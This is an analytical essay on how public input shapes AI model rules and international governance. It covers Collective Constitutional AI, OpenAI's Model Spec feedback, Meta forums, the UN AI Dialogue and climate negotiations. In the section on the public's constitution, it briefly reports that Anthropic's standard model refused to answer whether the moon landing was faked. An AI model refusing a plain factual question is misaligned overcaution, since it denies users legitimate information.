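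A newer experiment, reported in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), used ratings from 1,095 participants to train models on different groups' feedback, instead of asking people to choose among finished models. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher for models trained on liberals' feedback than for those trained on conservatives', and 0.046 higher for models trained on white participants' feedback than for those trained on Black participants'. Training on women's feedback instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. All three differences were statistically significant.

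These comparisons are extreme, because each model learned from one group alone. A real exercise is more likely to have, say, 60% liberals where it should have 50%. If the effect grows in proportion to the group's share, that imbalance would change the emotional-awareness score by only about 0.005. An imbalance of this size may hardly matter for general qualities such as tone, but it could matter more for a question that sharply divides the groups, such as how a chatbot should discuss abortion.

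### What the public's constitution changed

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. They then had to choose which of those to use.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule, in which principles that most participants chose also govern the model for people who disagree. Huang and colleagues did try to limit this. Software sorted participants into groups that tended to vote alike, and found two, one almost twice as large as the other. For each statement, the organisers multiplied the estimated share of each group that agreed:

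score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

They kept the highest-scoring statements, those at about 0.72 or above. A statement that 98% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agreed with would have the support of about 88% of participants, but it would score 0.69 and be dropped. A statement that 86% of each group agreed with would score 0.74 and be kept, despite having less support overall.

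This rule protects only minorities that are large and distinct enough for the software to find. If disabled people made up 5% of a group and all of them opposed a statement, the group's support would be only five percentage points lower than if they had all agreed. The criticism is therefore partly right, and the rule can't help people whom the initial screening excluded.

Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own standard one, with the same data and settings, so differences between the models should come from the two texts. About half of the ideas in the texts overlapped. The public's version emphasised objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people more than Anthropic's did, and it described good behaviour more often than bad.

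The two models did equally well in tests of language and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, especially on disability. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness. They judged the standard model slightly more harmless, by 22 points on a chess-style rating scale, which means raters would prefer it in about 53% of direct comparisons.

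The public's values may not have caused every difference between the two models. The standard constitution repeats some ideas and uses the word "harmless" six times, whereas the organisers removed repetition from the public's version. That editing alone could have made the public's model slightly less cautious. Training a third model on the standard constitution with its repetitions removed would separate the two explanations.

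The public's model also matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the standard model did, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give a political opinion, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. People who want an impartial AI don't want it to repeat their own views, so a model that follows the public's instructions can match the public's opinions less closely. The public's model was more forthcoming on questions of fact. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

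### What OpenAI changed and what it didn't

OpenAI's participants ranked replies without reading the Model Spec. The company had one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Spec and compared the two sets of rankings. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time.

If OpenAI counted pairs of replies, tossing a coin would produce 50% agreement, so the result would be weaker evidence of public support for the Spec than it seems. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted vague rules. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect what the model had already learned about people's tastes rather than what the Spec says.

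The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn them into proposed changes. A researcher read the answers and suggested new rules, and separately a model looked for patterns of disagreement, drafted changes and tested whether they brought the Spec closer to people's rankings. The researcher caught things that the automated method missed, such as participants wanting the AI to notice indirect signs that someone was suicidal, but reading the answers by hand would be hard with many more participants.

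OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals, adopted some, deferred others, and set others aside for reasons of principle or practicality. OpenAI explained its caution in two of the areas where people had disagreed with the Spec. It feared that looser rules on political content could allow large-scale manipulation, and it said that participants had judged erotica without considering children's safety or whether users might become emotionally dependent.

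Those are good reasons not to simply adopt the most popular reply. But participants hadn't considered children's safety because OpenAI didn't ask them to. OpenAI could have told the same people its concerns and asked them to rank the replies again. It also didn't check the final proposals with them, so nobody knows whether they would have agreed that the changes were what they wanted.

OpenAI says that public input is less likely to change rules that rank higher in its Model Spec's order of priority. The public therefore has more say over a model's default tone than over the firmest limits on what it will do. Other channels, including the law, may matter more for those limits.

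### Panels of residents

Some panels on AI have worked for governments or a general audience rather than for one company. In November 2023, 11 members of the public formed a People's Panel on AI. They attended and discussed events at the AI Fringe, a programme that ran alongside the Bletchley summit, then gave their verdict and made recommendations. Eleven people are too few to represent a country, but they could report how the debate looked to people who didn't work on AI.

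The panel has had little, if any, visible effect on policy. Jeni Tennison directs Connected by Data, the organisation behind it. In the Deccan Herald after the 2026 summit in New Delhi, she writes that the few civil-society organisations at the Bletchley roundtables visibly influenced the chair's summary. She makes no such claim for the panel, although she would have good reason to mention any influence it had. The civil-society organisations were in the room with ministers and company heads, while the panel took part in a parallel event.

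*Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* describes discussions of three and a half or six hours among residents of Nigeria, Japan and Germany in mid-2024. Participants considered how generative AI should develop in education, public services or the arts, and suggested measures. They had more time than most online exercises allow, but no particular authority had to respond to their suggestions. The recommendations of a government-convened panel, such as Belgium's 2024 citizens' panel on AI, at least have an obvious recipient. Researchers could compare them with the government's positions before and after the panel.

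### The company asks the questions and makes the decision

Critics object that public input means little when a company chooses the questions and can ignore the answers. PRISM shows that the choice of questions matters even when the participants stay the same. One open model ranked high when people discussed controversial subjects but not when they could talk about anything, and one of Anthropic's models showed the opposite pattern. An organiser could therefore change which model appears most popular by choosing the topics.

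Organisers can also exclude a value by judging it irrelevant. The organisers of Collective Constitutional AI removed the statement that AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to report anything. This was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but an AI agent that can send messages could report illegal activity, which some people will strongly want and others will find alarming.

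Meta says it chooses forum subjects that are important, difficult and broader than a single product. Outside academics and non-profits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, also checked the briefing materials for the 2025 forum. Stanford publishes the forums' results. Writing for Meta in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024) argues that this lets other companies, researchers and governments use them. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, outside organisations can submit their own questions, and the project invites companies and governments to commit in advance to taking the answers into account.

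These arrangements should make the questions and the briefing fairer, but the companies still decide what to do with the answers. A company can keep a promise to take answers into account and still reject all of them. Meta gives one example of a forum affecting a product, saying that its 2022 forum on virtual reality played a direct role in the launch of mute assist, a speech-detection tool for public virtual worlds. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists findings but no product changes. Some of the findings are specific enough for anyone to test on the six companies' agents. For example, participants wanted agents to ask users about their cultural preferences rather than guess them from location or language.

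A company can also emphasise the results it likes. Cohere's chief AI officer said that the forum's results underscored "the importance of our key focus areas", namely security, privacy and safeguards. That may be true, but a result that supports existing plans can't show whether the public had any influence. Readers would learn more from what each company did about a finding that went against its plans.

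OpenAI comes closest to this, since it published its data and described both changes it made and changes it didn't make. It rightly argues that some risks, such as mass political persuasion, don't show up when one person judges one reply, so experts have to weigh them too. It also says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that public feedback helps "keep humanity in control of how AI is used", which is a large claim for an exercise in which about 1,000 people ranked replies the company had selected.

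Anthropic's survey asked Americans whom they trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Only 15% trusted AI companies, the lowest figure for any institution listed, while 43% trusted independent experts. The survey also asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity. The most common choice was holding companies legally liable for harm, which 47% put in their top three. Anthropic published these unflattering answers and pointed to its own policy proposals, which include mandatory independent safety tests and government power to block dangerous systems. Its summary of the proposals doesn't mention legal liability.

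## What turns presence into influence on the decision?

Researchers measure influence indirectly because nobody can observe what others would have decided without a particular participant. They compare a country's opening position with the final text, look for submitted wording in drafts, count the recommendations an authority adopts, or ask the people involved.

### Comparing positions with outcomes

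Weiler scored countries at the 2010 climate talks by how close the outcome came to their stated positions, but a stated position may be a bargaining tactic. If the outcome is 30 on a 0-to-100 scale, the most distant position is 70 points away. Of two countries that wanted 30, one that asked for 30 scores 100 and one that asked for 50 scores 71, even though the second also got what it wanted and its exaggerated demand may have helped produce the result.

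Countries also care about some issues more than others. Weiler allowed for this with a second score, which gives more weight to the issues a country spoke about most. With two issues, it works like this:

weighted success = √(weight 1 × score 1² + weight 2 × score 2²)

Suppose a small state scores 90 on money for adaptation and 20 on carbon markets. Its unweighted average is 55, but if adaptation carries 80% of the weight, its score is 76, which is probably closer to how its delegates would judge the result. Some delegations spoke so rarely that there was little to count, so Weiler took half of each country's weights from statements by its main negotiating group. The score is therefore least reliable for countries that seldom get to speak, which are the ones a study of participation most needs to measure.

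The score also leaves out deals made elsewhere, which Weiler had no way to include. A government that gives way on climate may get something in return in a trade negotiation.

### Tracing a submission to the UN

Text tracing means looking for a participant's ideas or wording in later documents. The Global Network Initiative and its partner in Delhi, the Centre for Communication Governance, answered the UN's call for input to the 2026 Dialogue on AI. The table compares their submission, CCG and GNI (2026), with the four areas of emerging agreement that the Dialogue's co-chairs listed in September, as given in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

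| In the submission | In the co-chairs' four areas | Other possible sources |
|---|---|---|
| "Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI" | Almost identical wording | The General Assembly resolution behind the Dialogue |
| Coherence across AI governance processes | "greater coherence and complementarity among existing initiatives" | Anyone worried about overlapping initiatives |
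| Finance and capacity-building | Sustained investment and capacity-building | Governments, which put capacity-building first |
| Mandatory environmental reporting by AI companies | No match | – |
| Ways to hold states and companies to their commitments | No match | – |
| Children not mentioned among the priorities | Protecting children from AI-related harms | Other participants |

The closest match in wording is the weakest evidence of influence. The UN's form listed that theme, in words taken from the resolution, and asked people to choose up to four priorities. The two organisations copied the whole list but chose four other themes. Software that only counted shared phrases would credit them with a theme they had not chosen.

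The match on coherence is at least something they asked for, but the co-chairs could easily have written it anyway. As an invented example, suppose a researcher starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a submission influenced the summary, and assumes that an influential submission always leaves a match. If the co-chairs would have included the point 90% of the time without the submission, finding it in the summary raises the estimate only to 11%. If they would have included it only 2% of the time, the estimate rises to 85%. A researcher tracing influence should therefore look for unusual proposals.

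Even an unusual proposal can have several sources. CCG and GNI wanted a common vocabulary, so that regulators could recognise when one country's "high-risk" system was another's "sensitive" one. At the Dialogue in July, Costa Rica suggested "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) says countries could achieve this through shared terminology and comparable risk categories, among other measures. If the 2027 Dialogue adopts a common vocabulary, Costa Rica and the two organisations could each plausibly claim credit.

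A better test is whether the text adopts a distinctive request made to the people about to write it. On 31 July, five civil-society coalitions asked the co-chairs to make a "precautionary approach" the baseline for developing and deploying AI, and to call for bans or moratoria on uses such as biometric mass surveillance (Global Network Initiative). Neither request appears in the four areas. This is evidence against strong influence on the main conclusions. But the four areas are a small part of an 18-page summary, and participants can also influence a text by keeping something out of it.

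To trace a phrase thoroughly, a researcher would check the resolution, the other 1,531 submissions, the speeches and any earlier drafts, then ask the drafters where it came from. The researcher would also need the official text, because quoted versions can differ. The Center on International Cooperation quotes the co-chairs as calling the UN "a distinctive platform", while the UN Innovation Network's version has "a distinctive convening platform". The difference hardly matters here, but a small change in a treaty clause can alter what it requires.

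### Counting recommendations and asking people

Counting adopted recommendations can give a misleading measure of an assembly's influence, though governments and organisers like to do it, probably because it is simple. Suppose an assembly makes 20 recommendations and the government accepts 12 (60%). If ministers had already planned nine of those, the assembly influenced at most three. If the organisers had split one accepted recommendation into five, the rate would have been 67%, with no change in policy. A count also gives a new leaflet the same weight as a new tax.

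People can also disagree about what counts as adoption. France's citizens' convention on climate made 149 proposals in 2020, and the government and its critics counted very different numbers as adopted, partly because many became law in a weaker form.

Participants know things that documents don't record, such as who persuaded whom over dinner. Klöck and Castro report a survey of island negotiators in which two-thirds said that being unable to attend every climate summit had affected their negotiating position "a lot". The negotiators may well be right, but those who want more travel money have a reason to say so, and they can't know what they would have achieved at a meeting they missed. A chair who wants a process to look inclusive, by contrast, will be tempted to tell everyone that their input mattered.

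Several measures together are more convincing than one, because their errors differ. Coincidence becomes unlikely if an unusual proposal appeared in a draft soon after someone made it and a drafter with nothing to gain names that person as the source.

### How small states pool their delegates

The Alliance of Small Island States represents 39 countries in the climate talks. Members agree on positions, divide the topics among themselves and let one delegate speak for all of them. If each country sent three people, the alliance would have 117 delegates, almost seven for each of the 17 meetings that ran in parallel at the 2014 summit.

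Pooling also helps countries that don't attend. Klöck and Castro studied 112 countries with populations of 11 million or less and found that an average of 27 sent nobody to the technical sessions between summits. An average of 13 missed the summits themselves, though almost all attended the most recent ones.

The best evidence that presence can influence a decision is the temperature goal in the 2015 Paris Agreement. Island states had campaigned for years to limit warming to 1.5°C, while most powerful states preferred 2°C. The agreement commits governments to stay well below 2°C and to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. The inclusion of such a distinctive number suggests that the islands influenced the text. But by then over a hundred countries, including some rich ones, supported the lower limit, and a scientific review had strengthened the case for it. The islands' efforts were probably necessary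 but not sufficient.

The islands have also failed to get what they proposed. In 1994 their alliance put forward the first draft, which called for industrialised countries to cut their carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005. This got their idea onto the agenda, but the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required cuts of about 5% in greenhouse gases, by a later date.

A group position also has drawbacks for its members. Singapore, a rich shipping and oil-refining centre, and Tuvalu both belong to the alliance, and each has to accept wording that suits the other. The group also has to meet before it can speak, which takes time that small delegations don't have.

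Small states can also get more from the few people they send. Klöck and Castro looked at three ways to do this: bringing in outside experts, sending veteran delegates and keeping the same team. The poorest countries and small island states relied most on outside experts, and a few delegations consisted of a single outside expert. An expert from a think tank brings legal or scientific knowledge, but may also bring the think tank's priorities.

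The most experienced teams were tiny, and beyond about ten delegates, larger teams had less experience on average. Part of the reason is that Klöck and Castro measured experience as the average number of earlier meetings attended by the most experienced quarter of a team. In a team of four, that quarter is one person, who might have attended 20 meetings. If the country adds 12 people and the next three most experienced have attended four meetings each, the average falls from 20 to eight, even though the veteran is still on the team. Klöck and Castro warn that their data are noisy, especially for the smallest teams, and they did not measure whether experienced teams achieved more.

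### Reserved seats and co-chairs

Reserving a role for an under-represented group puts one of its members among the people who decide. The strongest evidence that this changes decisions comes from India, where the law reserves a third of village council presidencies for women. In the places studied, officials allocated these reservations effectively at random. *Women as Policy Makers* (Chattopadhyay and Duflo, 2004) compared 265 councils in two states. Where a woman had to hold the presidency, the council invested more in what women had complained about most, such as drinking water. Because of the random allocation, it is hard to attribute this difference to villages friendlier to women choosing female leaders.

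Those presidents had budgets to spend, unlike the co-chairs of the UN's AI Dialogue, whose main power is to write the summary. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia wrote it in 2026. Nobody negotiates the text, so the co-chairs have real power in deciding which points count as emerging agreement. But a chair is supposed to be neutral, so a small country that takes the role may find it harder to press its own case.

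When the United Nations sought co-leads for the 2026 thematic discussions, it asked for applicants from outside government at the level of "senior representative or equivalent". That requirement makes sense for someone who will share a stage with a minister, but it rules out most people who have been subject to a bad automated decision. Rebecca Finlay, the head of a non-profit organisation, co-led the discussion on safe and secure AI and later set out what should happen next in a commentary for Fortune (Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*). The role evidently gives its holder a wider audience, but a text trace would be needed to show whether it also changed the co-chairs' summary.

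### Making the authority answer

In 2019 the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community, a region of fewer than 80,000 people, created a permanent citizens' dialogue. A council of 24 citizens, normally drawn from former assembly members, chooses the subjects and follows up on the results. Assemblies of up to 50 residents, selected by lot, make recommendations on each one. Members of parliament and the responsible minister must then discuss the recommendations with the assembly in public, say which ones they will carry out, and give reasons for rejecting any. They meet again later to review progress.

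This makes people harder to ignore. A minister can still reject a proposal, but has to defend that decision in front of the people who made the proposal. The citizens' council also outlasts any single assembly. The public replies make influence easier to study because they leave a record of what politicians accepted and what they later did.

The evidence is limited because there is no similar region without a duty to answer to use as a comparison. Politicians may accept what they had already planned, or they may give a polite answer instead of acting. The region's parliament also has only 25 members, who can hardly avoid meeting the people they turn down. A duty to answer might be much weaker at the UN, where the diplomat responsible for answering may have moved to another post.

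CCG and GNI asked for a lighter version at the UN, with public summaries of how people's input had shaped the outcome. An official who spent 15 minutes on each of the 1,532 submissions, sorting its proposals and noting what happened to them, would need only about ten weeks. OpenAI voluntarily published something similar after its public-input exercise, listing the changes it did and didn't make, but organisers can stop giving explanations they aren't required to give.

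### The Global Assembly of 2021

The Global Assembly on climate recruited more widely than almost any other citizens' assembly. Its organisers chose 100 places around the world by a lottery weighted towards populous areas. In each place a local organisation, called a community host, approached several residents. The organisers then selected 100 members from these residents, balancing traits such as age, sex, education and views on climate change. Hosts helped members with internet access and interpretation, so people who could not have used an ordinary online consultation were able to take part.

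The method still filtered participants, because hosts chose whom to approach. A development charity and a village school would probably find different volunteers on the same street, and quotas can correct only the differences that organisers measure.

The assembly's members met online from October to December 2021 and presented a declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow in early November. An evaluation led by researchers at the University of Canberra found little effect on the negotiations. The timing alone made a large effect unlikely, because governments had settled most of their positions before the members first met, and the summit ended weeks before the assembly did. Negotiators also didn't have to reply to the declaration.

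Its supporters could say that a first attempt had to prove that a global assembly was possible, and it did. Some of them have since tried to secure political backing earlier. The Iswe Foundation, co-founded by one of the 2021 organisers, has promoted a permanent global citizens' assembly and sought support from governments, including Brazil, which hosted the 2025 climate summit. A government sponsor can deliver an assembly's proposals to a summit, but the other governments there don't have to discuss them. The host also has to look for compromise, so it may not push proposals that others dislike.

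### Regional meetings with their own mandate

The first UN Dialogue on AI followed months of consultations on several continents. Aneja and Gupta want to replace one-off consultations with a hub-and-spoke structure of recurring regional meetings with the authority and money to shape the Dialogue's priorities over time. In *Participation Doesn't End When the Room Closes* (2026), Diana Mosquera, who runs an organisation in Ecuador and spoke on a panel in Geneva, similarly asks for agendas well in advance, multilingual regional consultations between sessions, funding for poorer organisations and ways to contribute without travelling.

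CCG and GNI suggested using the national and regional branches of the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting on internet policy. They also wanted working groups from different sectors to prepare proposals between the 2026 and 2027 sessions. Using existing branches would cost less than building new institutions, but it would give an advantage to people who already attend internet policy meetings.

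A mandate separates these proposals from more consultation. For example, the Dialogue could guarantee each region a written answer to its main proposal and one item on the global agenda that the co-chairs could not remove. The region would then influence what everyone discusses even if it lost the argument. Without such a rule, the co-chairs can treat a regional report like any other submission.

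No one has directly tested regional hubs in AI governance. Chatham House points to existing regional projects, such as Brazil's national AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. These suggest that countries can cooperate without waiting for global agreement. But a single government runs Brazil's programme, so it is weak evidence about how a forum would work when it has to reconcile many governments' positions.

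Hubs could also filter out some people and views in new ways. A lawyer from Togo might get to a meeting in Accra more easily than to one in Geneva, but attending both would cost her more. The largest country in a region may dominate its hub, and a single regional position can hide disagreement, just as a Group of 77 statement can. Publishing minority views alongside the regional position would help show this disagreement at almost no cost.

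### What if the powerful don't want to move?

Sceptics object that none of these designs can change the behaviour of a government or company that doesn't want to change. Chatham House says the UN process cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China. Aneja and Gupta, who support the Dialogue, add that people have been documenting many of AI's harms for years, so another channel for evidence may not be what is missing.

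The objection is largely right about the firmest refusals. Even where small states have won the wording they wanted, other states have not always acted on it. Governments accepted the 1.5°C goal in Paris, for example, but their pledges to cut emissions have fallen well short of it.

It is less convincing as a reason to ignore participation. Many governments have no fixed view on issues such as how to report AI incidents, and a well-prepared delegate with a good proposal could persuade them. In Weiler's data, countries did better on issues they cared about a lot when they used cooperative tactics such as exchanging concessions, while hard tactics such as threats made no clear difference. This is a correlation from one negotiation, and negotiators rated their own tactics, but it fits the idea that persuasion can change some outcomes.

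Countries can also act without those unwilling to join. EJIL:Talk! identifies wider access to AI, and the ability to set conditions on it, as the theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments. Chatham House suggests coalitions that pool computing resources or agree on standards for detecting deepfakes. Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to give governments and campaigners practical tools, including disclosure requirements and standards for public purchasing. A ministry buying an AI system for its welfare office can, without a treaty, require the seller to explain how people can appeal against the system's decisions. Ten small countries that insist on the same clause have more leverage than one, although a large AI company could still decide to forgo their business.
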